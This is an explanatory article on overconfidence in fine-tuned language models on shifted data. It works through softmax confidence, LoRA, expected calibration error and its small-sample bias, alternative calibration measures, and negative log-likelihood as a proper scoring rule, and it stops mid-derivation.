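# Overconfidence of fine-tuned language models on shifted data, and what calibration metrics reveal about it

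## Confidence, fine-tuning and shifted data

A language model is overconfident when the average probability it gives its answers is higher than the share of those answers that are right. This is common after fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. It usually gets worse when the test questions differ from the training questions. It matters most when a person or program uses the probability to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first.

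Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, report a typical case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options each. The model got 81.6% right on new questions from the same set, but only 37.3% on college physics questions, where blind guessing would get 25%. The probabilities it gave its answers did not fall to match. Its expected calibration error on the physics questions, a measure explained in the next section, was 38.1 percentage points. The average probability of its chosen answers was therefore about 75% if it was overconfident at every level of probability, and lower if it was underconfident at some. If the average was 75%, the wrong answers must have averaged at least 61%, even if the model gave every right answer a probability of 100%.

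### How a multiple-choice answer gets a probability

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For every token that could come next, it computes a logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) use these logits to test models on multiple-choice questions. They put each question into a fixed template that starts with an instruction to select one of the choices, followed by the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The next token should be a letter, so they keep only the logits of A, B, C and D.

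The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of option i and K is the number of options. The results are all positive and sum to one.

Take an invented question in the style of a college physics exam. A satellite moves to a circular orbit with four times the radius; by what factor does its period grow? The right answer is 8, because the period grows with the radius to the power 3/2. Suppose the model produces these logits:

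| Option | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 4.1% |
| B: 4 | 4 | 54.60 | 83.1% |
| C: 8 | 2 | 7.39 | 11.2% |
| D: 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.5% |

The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Here it answers B with 83% confidence. B is wrong, and the model gives the right answer a probability of only 11%.

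The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four would not change them. Doubling every logit in the table would double the differences. B would still be the answer, but its probability would rise from 83% to 98%. Two models can therefore give identical answers to every question and have very different confidence.

The procedure also forces a choice among the four options, without allowing "I don't know", so confidence can never fall below 25%. Even when the model's most likely continuation is not one of the four letters, the letters are still assigned probabilities that sum to one.

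From here on, confidence means the softmax probability of the top-ranked answer. Some researchers instead ask a model to state in words how sure it is, which can give quite different numbers.

### Accuracy, calibration and overconfidence

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's top-ranked answer is correct. A correct answer counts the same whether the model's confidence in it is 30% or 99%.

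Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy across a set of answers. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. The satellite question alone cannot show bad calibration, since a well-calibrated model also gets about one in six of its 83% confidence answers wrong. If 50 out of 100 answers at that level were wrong, the model would be poorly calibrated.

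A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. A weak model need not be overconfident. If it gets 40% of a hard test right with confidence around 40%, users can tell from its confidence that it is often wrong. A model that gets 82% right with an average confidence of 95% is more accurate but overconfident by 13 points. In the physics case above, accuracy is low and the gap between confidence and accuracy is large.

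### Fine-tuning and the loss

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and continues training on far less data. OpenBookQA, for example, has about 4,960 training questions. Yang and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with four questions per step, or roughly eight passes over the set.

At each step the training procedure scores the model with a loss, a number that it tries to make small. For multiple-choice questions this is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer:

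$$L = -\ln p_{\text{correct}}$$

In the satellite example, the correct option has a probability of 0.112, so the loss is about 2.18. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.01 at 0.99. The other three options affect the loss only through the softmax, because any probability they hold reduces that of the correct option. Most of the papers describe lowering this loss as maximizing the likelihood of the correct token, which is equivalent.

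An optimizer is the rule for changing the weights. At each step, it uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, to move the weights in a direction that should lower the loss. The usual choice is AdamW, which scales each weight's step by its recent gradients and shrinks the weights slightly.

### LoRA

Training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, partly because the optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. Yang and colleagues put the total at three times the memory needed to load the weights. Most experiments in this field therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

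Inside the model, a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

$$h = W a + B A a$$

Here h is the layer's output. Yang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and set the rank to 8. In this model, such a matrix in an attention layer, which relates tokens to one another, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the original matrix. This restricts what training can change, because the product BA can shift the layer's output along at most eight independent directions.

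Yang and colleagues added such pairs to the query and value matrices in the attention layers and to the output layer. The pairs have about 6 million trained parameters in total, which is less than 0.1% of the model but more than a thousand for every training question in OpenBookQA.

Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model starts with all the abilities of the pretrained one, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BLoB*. After training, the engineer can add BA to W, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. Leaving 99.9% of the weights untouched does not prevent overconfidence. Cong and colleagues used LoRA, with AdamW, to train the overconfident physics model described at the start of this section.

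### Testing on shifted data

In-distribution data are test data from the same source as the fine-tuning data. For a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, these are OpenBookQA questions that were not used in training. Distribution shift is a difference between the fine-tuning data and the test data, for example in subject, difficulty or wording. Yang and colleagues test models under distribution shift because models in real use have to handle questions from outside the domain of their fine-tuning data.

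They fine-tune a model's LoRA weights on OpenBookQA, then test it on other question sets without further training. For each set, they report accuracy and two measures of how good the model's probabilities are (expected calibration error and negative log-likelihood).

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reprints an OpenBookQA question that gives an idea of the starting level. The question is what the sun is responsible for, and the options are puppies learning tricks, children growing up, flowers wilting in a vase, and plants sprouting, blooming and wilting. The last is correct because the sun supplies the energy for physical cycles on Earth.

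For the smaller shift, Yang and colleagues use ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the easier and harder parts of another collection of multiple-choice science questions. The format hardly changes, because they kept the same prompt template and removed the few ARC questions with three or five options (four of 299 in ARC-Challenge's evaluation set and three of 570 in ARC-Easy's).

The larger shift comes from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that it has 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, with at least 100 per subject. About 100 questions are enough for a rough estimate of accuracy in a subject, but each answer moves that estimate by about one percentage point.

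Which MMLU subjects count as the larger shift depends on the paper:

| Paper | Model | MMLU subjects for the larger shift |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | computer science, engineering, law and health (15 separate tasks, from high school to professional level) |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | college chemistry and physics |
| Cong and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | college chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics |

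"Larger shift" scores from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same subjects. The original set had no physics. Later papers introduced the college-level science subjects, which are now the more common choice.

The words "smaller" and "larger" also reflect a judgement about the questions, not a measured distance between datasets. The judgement seems reasonable, since ARC stays close to school science and a college physics exam does not. But moving from OpenBookQA to MMLU changes both the subject and the difficulty, and the protocol alone cannot separate their effects.

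Yang and colleagues built the protocol to test Laplace-LoRA, a method that estimates how uncertain the LoRA weights are after ordinary fine-tuning, and presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2024. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that essentially all later work on Bayesian versions of LoRA takes its evaluation scheme from that paper. *BLoB* and the study by Cong and colleagues both follow it. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) does too, testing Llama-2-7B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B on ARC and on college chemistry and physics from MMLU. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) uses the same two MMLU subjects.

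A shared test makes results easier to compare, but Samplawski and colleagues raise two concerns about how widely the results from this one apply. They find that recent pretrained models already do so well on OpenBookQA, ARC and some of the other usual datasets that fine-tuning barely raises accuracy, and much of what a new method changes is the probabilities. They also note that most of the experiments use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Those are small by 2026 standards, and the protocol has produced much less evidence about larger models.

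## How expected calibration error is computed and what it means

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, call it the most popular measure of calibration, and the fine-tuning studies described above use it. ECE is easy to compute but harder to interpret, especially on a test of only a hundred questions.

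### The definition and the formula

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration at every confidence level p as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the confidence. The condition concerns only the top-ranked answer, so in the satellite question it uses the 83% on option B and ignores how the other 17% is divided among A, C and D.

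A finite test cannot check this condition directly. Confidence can take any value in a continuous range, so there may be only one answer at 83.1%, and that answer is simply right or wrong. ECE gets around this by grouping answers:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, and put each answer in the bin that contains its confidence.
2. In each bin, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence.
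3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these differences over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

As a formula:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

N is the number of questions, B the number of bins and n_b the number of answers in bin b. Empty bins add nothing. The result is a fraction, and multiplying it by 100 gives percentage points.

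Guo and colleagues credit expected calibration error to a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht. According to Nixon and colleagues, the 2015 definition left open how to form the bins and how to handle more than two classes. Guo and colleagues chose equal-width bins, 15 in their experiments, and used only the model's confidence in its top-ranked answer. That version became the convention. For example, *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) still uses 15 bins to compare fine-tuning methods for language models.

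### Ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten four-option questions. It gives five answers with 95% confidence, three with 75% and two with 55%. With 15 equal-width bins, each group falls into a different bin.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 3 | 60.0% | 35.0 points | 0.5 | 17.5 points |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 8.3 points | 0.3 | 2.5 points |
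| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 5.0 points | 0.2 | 1.0 point |

The ECE is 21 points. Most of it comes from the top bin, which has both the largest gap and the most answers. Overall, the model gets 60% of the ten questions right, with a mean confidence of 81%.

A reliability diagram plots each bin with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every bin on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins below the diagonal and underconfident in bins above it. The three bins in the example lie at (95, 60), (75, 67) and (55, 50), all below the diagonal. The model is slightly less accurate at 95% confidence than at 75%, which you can't tell from the ECE alone.

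Guo and colleagues use such diagrams to compare two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, classifies 55% of the pictures correctly, and its bars run roughly along the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet classifies 72% correctly, but its accuracy falls well short of its confidence. The ResNet is therefore more accurate but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 16.5 points compared with 4.9 for LeNet.

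A reliability diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so a bar based on two answers can look the same as one based on two thousand. Guo and colleagues therefore print a histogram of confidence above each diagram. They also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (35 points in the example), but they find it very sensitive to the choice of bins and less suited to small test sets.

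### ECE, mean confidence and accuracy

In the example, the ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, 81 minus 60, because the model is overconfident in all three bins. In general, the ECE is at least as large as that difference.

To see why, let g_b be mean confidence minus accuracy in bin b, so that it is positive for overconfidence. Each answer is in exactly one bin, so the weighted sum of these signed gaps is mean confidence minus accuracy for the whole test. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values:

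$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,|g_b| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,g_b\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

The two sides are equal unless some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. In that case, the gaps partly cancel on the right but still add up on the left.

This relation gives the previous section's estimate that mean confidence on the physics questions was at most about 75%, the sum of the accuracy (37.3%) and the ECE (38.1 points).

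The same relation limits overconfidence. Mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE no larger than its error rate. On pictures of house numbers, one of the classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested has an error rate of only 2.0% and an ECE of 0.4 points. Its mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 2.0 points, compared with 62.7 points for a model with 37.3% accuracy. ECE can rise from an easy test to a hard one partly because accuracy fell while confidence stayed much the same.

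ECE has no sign, so models with opposite faults can get the same score:

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten questions above | 81% | 60% | +21 points | 21 points |
| All answers at 55% confidence, 76% of them right | 55% | 76% | −21 points | 21 points |
| Half at 95% with 74% right, half at 55% with 76% right | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 21 points |

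Users should trust the first model's answers less than its confidence suggests, and the second model's answers more. The third model is overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the other half. Readers need the mean confidence or a reliability diagram, as well as the ECE, to tell these cases apart. A low ECE also doesn't show that confidence is informative, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, has an ECE of zero.

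### How the bins affect the result

Errors can cancel inside a bin, as they do in the overall average. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 91% confidence and is right on all of them. It gives the other half with 99% confidence and is right on 90% of them. Each group is off by 9 points. With ten bins, both groups fall into the bin from 90% to 100%, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. With 15 bins, an edge at 93.3% separates the groups, and the ECE is 9 points.

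Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 49 percentage points. The model in this case is overconfident on half of each bin and underconfident on the other half, so the errors cancel.

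Kumar and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real classifier, which was right on 64.3% of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. After adjusting its probabilities on held-out images, they measured its calibration error on 25,000 others. The measured error was about 2 points with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They squared the gaps in this experiment, but found the same pattern with ordinary ECE. Some of such an increase may come from sampling noise rather than error hidden by the coarser bins, because using more bins leaves fewer answers in each.

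Equal-width bins also work poorly for confident models. Nixon and colleagues point out that neural networks make most of their predictions with confidence near 100%, so one or two bins usually account for most of the ECE. An ECE computed with 15 bins may then be little more than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. It can still detect general overconfidence, but it is a poor measure of calibration on the less confident answers, which are often the ones a user would want to check.

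A small change in confidence can also change ECE sharply if it moves answers across a bin edge. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with 80% confidence, and gets all of the first 50 right but only 30 of the other 50. All 100 answers fall into one bin with 80% accuracy, so the ECE is zero. If the confidence of the second group rises to 80.1%, the groups fall into different bins, because with 15 bins there is an edge at exactly 80%. The first group is underconfident by 20 points and the second is overconfident by 20.1, so the ECE jumps to about 20. *ESD* (Yoon, Tee et al., 2023) notes in its review of earlier methods that such jumps make ECE awkward to use as a training loss.

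### The noise floor in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never has a measured ECE of zero. If it gives ten answers with 75% confidence, it cannot get exactly seven and a half of them right. The accuracy in each bin falls above or below the confidence by chance, and ECE counts deviations in both directions as positive. Small samples therefore push ECE upward.

The size of this effect is easy to approximate. Suppose N answers fill B bins equally, so each bin has n = N/B answers, and each answer is right with probability p, exactly as its confidence indicates. The number of right answers in a bin follows a binomial distribution, and the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of

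$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)B}{N}}$$

If n is not too small, the accuracy is roughly normally distributed around p. The average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Every bin has the same expected gap, so the weighted average is also

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)B}{N}}$$

For 100 questions, 15 filled bins and p = 0.6, this gives about 15 points. This result uses the same p for every bin, which is realistic only if the confidences lie close together and the bins are narrow.

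Four-option questions with the usual 15 equal-width bins are a more relevant case. Confidence cannot fall below 25%, so the lowest three bins are always empty, and the fourth can contain only confidences between 25% and 26.7%. That leaves 11 bins in practice. If the answers are evenly spread over them, p(1−p) averages about 0.19, and the noise floor depends on the number of questions as follows:

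| Questions | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 12 points |
| 500 | about 5 points |
| 1,000 | about 4 points |
| 5,000 | about 2 points |

The approximation works well even on the ten-question example. For a perfectly calibrated model with the same ten confidences, applying it bin by bin gives an expected ECE of 15.5 points, and the exact binomial calculation gives 15.6. The 21 points in the example are therefore only about 5 points more than a perfectly calibrated model would get on average.

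Published simulations provide another check on the formula. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) generated artificial predictions with a known calibration error, computed the binned error from samples, and repeated this 1,000 times. They averaged the squared gaps and took the square root, so the formula for this comparison omits the factor of 0.8, which comes from absolute deviations. One set of simulations spread the confidences evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the average of p(1−p) one sixth. For 5,000 predictions in 15 bins, the formula then gives 2.2 points. Roelofs and colleagues report that the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model can be off by 2 points at that size.

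For 200 predictions, the formula gives noise of 11 points. Roelofs and colleagues find that, with that many predictions, a measured error of 12 points can correspond to a true error of 5 or 8, depending on how the confidences are distributed. This also fits the formula, because when the gaps are squared, the square of the measured error is roughly the sum of the squares of the noise and the true error. Noise of 11 points and a true error of 5 therefore give a measured error of about 12. The simulations used evenly spread confidences and confidences modelled on image classifiers, so they support the formula but do not test it on language models.

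Roelofs and colleagues also asked how large a calibration error must be before a test can detect it. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500 predictions, the error had to exceed 10 points to be detected reliably. The smallest subjects in MMLU fall in this second range, with about 100 questions each.

The ECE of 38.1 points on about 100 physics questions is far above the noise floor, so the upward bias does not cast doubt on that result. The bias is greatest for well-calibrated models and mostly disappears when the true gaps are large. If a bin's true overconfidence is 40 points, chance will rarely make it look underconfident, so random deviations up and down cancel in the average instead of all counting as positive. The ECE still has an ordinary sampling error of perhaps 5 points, which is the standard deviation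 of the accuracy.

The noise matters more when two methods both have ECEs of around 10 to 15 points on such a test, and it can affect them unequally. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90 of its 100 answers with 97% confidence and the other ten with 63%. Its expected ECE is only about 2.5 points, compared with 12 for a perfectly calibrated model that spreads its answers evenly over 11 bins. A remedy that makes an overconfident model less certain may spread its answers over more bins, so it can reduce the real calibration error while adding noise to the measured ECE.

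Lin and colleagues run each configuration with three random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation, which is good practice for showing how much the training varies. But the mean ECE is still biased upward, because each run's ECE is. The runs also share the same test questions, so the standard deviation does not show how much the result would change with different questions.

### Alternatives to the standard ECE

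The simplest change is to use equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of answers, so none are crowded or nearly empty. In simulations that Roelofs and colleagues modelled on real image classifiers, equal-mass bins had consistently less bias than equal-width ones. Nixon and colleagues found that rankings of recalibration methods also changed much less with equal-mass bins as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50. The number of bins still matters, and errors can cancel inside a bin.

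Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins automatically. Their method starts with a few equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never decreases from one bin to the next. They used the resulting measure to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true calibration error for seven classifiers, compared with three when they used standard ECE.

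The stopping rule assumes that more confident answers are at least as likely to be right as less confident ones, and that any exception in the data is due to chance. Roelofs and colleagues defend this assumption for test data from the same source as the training data and explicitly exclude shifts between the two. The assumption is less safe for a fine-tuned model on unfamiliar questions. If the model really is less accurate at 95% confidence than at 75%, the method will stop adding bins too early.

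A debiased estimator keeps the bins but subtracts an estimate of the sampling noise. For squared gaps there is a simple formula, which Kumar and colleagues take from meteorology:

$$\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\left[\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(b)\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

The second term in the brackets estimates how much chance alone adds to the squared gap. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of samples needed for a given relative precision grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than linearly. They know of no such formula for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, so they simulate random variation in each bin's accuracy, measure how much it raises the ECE, and subtract that amount. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the corrected values were closer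 to those from a much larger sample than the uncorrected ones were.

The correction can fail when bins are too small. In the ten-question example, with only two or three answers per bin, the formula for squared gaps gives about −0.05, which is impossible for a true squared error. The correction also removes only the noise, so any error that cancels inside a bin remains hidden. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins did better than their own method when the model was perfectly calibrated, but somewhat worse on realistic, miscalibrated models.

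Standard ECE also ignores the probabilities of lower-ranked options. Classwise ECE includes them by computing a separate error for each class and averaging over the classes. For the satellite question, it includes the 11% that the model gave to the correct answer, C. If the model is well calibrated, C should be correct in about 11% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of about 11%.

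The way calibration error is computed can change how effective a method appears. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the accuracy observed at that level on held-out data. On ImageNet, it cut the standard ECE from 6.7 to 1.5 points, a reduction of 78%. The error computed separately for each class fell only from 22.4 to 18.1 points, or 19%. Histogram binning directly corrects the gaps that ECE measures, so it looked more successful on the standard score than on the classwise one.

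For multiple-choice questions, the classes are the letters A to D, and the answer each letter stands for changes with every question. A classwise measure is therefore mainly useful for checking whether a model favours certain letters and whether its second and third choices have sensible probabilities.

Scores with similar names may not be comparable, because papers and software use the names differently. Nixon and colleagues call the classwise version with equal-width bins static calibration error (SCE) and the one with equal-mass bins adaptive calibration error (ACE). *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines both the same way. But *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used program for SCE combines the classes before computing the error. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural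 Networks* (2021) uses the term adaptive ECE for a version with equal-mass bins that covers only the top-ranked answer.

Some measures don't use bins, such as the expected squared difference (ESD) proposed by Yoon and colleagues. For each answer, ESD takes all answers with the same or lower confidence and compares the number that are correct with the number expected from their confidences. It divides each difference by the total number of answers in the test, squares the results and averages them. ESD is zero only for perfect calibration, and its estimator includes a correction for the upward bias. Yoon and colleagues designed ESD to be added to the training loss, but still used ECE with 20 bins to evaluate the trained models.

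ESD, which doesn't use bins, can also jump. In the example with two groups at 80%, it rises from zero to 0.005 when the second group moves to 80.1%, and its square root rises to about 7 percentage points. This happens because perfect calibration requires the right accuracy at each exact confidence level. When all the answers are at 80%, their average accuracy is correct. After the small change there are two confidence levels, and accuracy doesn't match confidence at either.

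Smooth calibration error avoids this by limiting how sharply a measure can distinguish between similar confidences. Let c be the confidence of an answer, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The measure is

$$\max_{w}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(c)\,(y-c)\bigr]\bigr|$$

The weight w(c) must stay between −1 and 1, and it cannot change by more than the confidence does. Binned ECE has the same form, except that the weight can switch freely between −1 and 1 from one bin to the next. In the 80% example, the weights for 80% and 80.1% must be nearly equal, so the two groups' errors almost cancel, and the smooth calibration error is about 0.06 points.

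Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proposed a closely related measure, the distance from calibration, in 2023. It is the smallest average change in the model's probabilities that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, moving the second group back to 80% is enough, so the distance is at most 0.05 points. The exact distance is hard to compute because it can depend on the questions themselves as well as on the confidences and results. Smooth calibration error approximates it using only the confidences and results.

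These measures are stable, but a low value is a weaker guarantee for someone who relies on exact confidence levels. A program that accepts only answers with more than 80% confidence would accept all of the second group in the example and none of the first. Only 60% of the accepted answers would be right, even though the smooth calibration error is close to zero.

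## How negative log-likelihood is computed and what it means

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, averaged over all questions. It is the fine-tuning loss, computed on test questions instead of training ones. Lower values are better. Unlike ECE, NLL scores each question separately, so it needs no bins. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than hesitant ones.

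### The formula and the uniform guess

For N questions, with p_n the probability that the model gives to the correct option of question n:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n$$

If a model gives the correct option a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.61. Each further tenfold drop in that probability adds 2.30, so the loss has no upper limit.

The natural benchmark is a uniform guess, which gives each of the K options a probability of 1/K. Its NLL is ln K whatever the correct answers are, which is 0.693 for two options and 1.386 for four. A model with a higher NLL would score better if it gave every option the same probability.

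Models with good accuracy can still have a high NLL. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with AdamW on the small version of WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank and two candidate words to fill it. The model chose the right word 70.3% of the time, but its NLL was 3.27, almost five times the 0.693 it would have had by giving each word a probability of 50%.

Raising e to the power of minus the NLL gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers, a kind of average that very small values pull down sharply. For the WinoGrande model it is 3.8%, compared with 50% for uniform guessing. For the overconfident physics model from the first section, which had an NLL of 2.29, it is about 10%, compared with 25% for uniform guessing.

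### The ten questions again

The ten questions from the previous section show where a high NLL comes from. ECE uses only the confidence in each answer, but NLL also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. If the model splits it evenly over the other three options, a wrong answer with 95% confidence leaves the correct option with 5%/3, or about 1.7%.

| Confidence | Result | Questions | Probability of the correct option | Loss per question | Total loss |
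|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | right | 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 95% | wrong | 2 | 1.7% | 4.09 | 8.19 |
| 75% | right | 2 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 75% | wrong | 1 | 8.3% | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 55% | right | 1 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 55% | wrong | 1 | 15% | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The losses add up to 13.90, so the NLL is 1.39. That is no better than a uniform guess, although the model gets 60% of the questions right and guessing would get 25%. The two errors at 95% confidence account for 59% of the total loss.

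If the model gave the same ten answers with 60% confidence each, its NLL would fall to 1.11. Raising confidence from 60% to 95% lowers the NLL of a right answer by 0.46 but raises that of a wrong one by 2.08, so it reduces the average NLL only if more than 82% of the answers are right. Only 60% of the five answers given at 95% confidence were right.

When the model's top choice is wrong, NLL also depends on how much of the remaining probability goes to the correct option. If the correct option had held all of it on each of the four questions the model got wrong, the NLL would have been 0.95 instead of 1.39, but the ECE would still have been 21 points.

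The 60% example suggests a second benchmark, which takes accuracy into account. A model with accuracy a could give every answer a confidence of exactly a and split the rest evenly. With four options, its NLL would be

$$-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{3}$$

| Accuracy | NLL at constant confidence equal to accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.39 |
| 37.3% | 1.35 |
| 60% | 1.11 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.25 |

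At the physics model's accuracy of 37.3%, this calibrated but crude forecast scores 1.35, barely below the uniform guess. A model with low accuracy on a subject can therefore avoid a very high NLL by lowering its confidence, but it can't get a low NLL that way.

### Why honest probabilities score best

NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well, and NLL meets this stronger condition.

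Let q_i be the true probability that option i is correct and p_i the probability that the model reports. The expected loss is the sum of −q_i ln p_i over the options. Reporting the true probabilities would give the sum of −q_i ln q_i. Because ln x is never larger than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1, the difference between the two is

$$\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = -\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\ge\; -\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right) = \sum_i q_i-\sum_i p_i = 0$$

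Predicting any probabilities other than the true ones therefore raises the expected loss. The difference on the left is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Negative log-likelihood uses only the probability given to the correct option, but over many questions it can encourage accurate probabilities for all the options. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example. On a single question where the first of three options is correct, the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) get the same loss. If, over many such questions, the first option is correct 80% of the time, the second 20% and the third never, the first forecast matches these frequencies and has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.64 for the second.

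The logarithm is essential because scoring a model by the average probability it gives to the correct answer, with higher values better, would encourage overconfidence. Suppose one of four answers has a 60% chance of being right and the other three are equally likely. A model that reports these probabilities would score 0.41 on average, while one that reports 100% for the first answer would score 0.60. Gneiting and Raftery reject the equivalent score for continuous quantities because it is improper, despite its intuitive appeal.

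ECE is not a proper score either, because a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) make this their main argument against comparing models by calibration error. They point out that a proper score can be derived from the loss someone would incur by trusting the probabilities when making decisions. A low score then means that the probabilities lead to good decisions, which a low calibration error does not guarantee.

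Negative log-likelihood is proper, meaning that its expected value on new questions is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. A model can still become overconfident if training has already fitted the answers to its training questions.

### Calibration and refinement

An NLL can be high because the model's confidence is wrong or because the model doesn't know the answers. To separate these causes, group the questions on which the model gives the same set of probabilities p, and let c_i be the share of questions in the group for which option i is correct. The average loss in the group is the sum of −c_i ln p_i. Adding and subtracting the sum of c_i ln c_i splits it into two parts:

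$$-\sum_i c_i\ln p_i = \underbrace{\sum_i c_i\ln\frac{c_i}{p_i}}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\Bigl(-\sum_i c_i\ln c_i\Bigr)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

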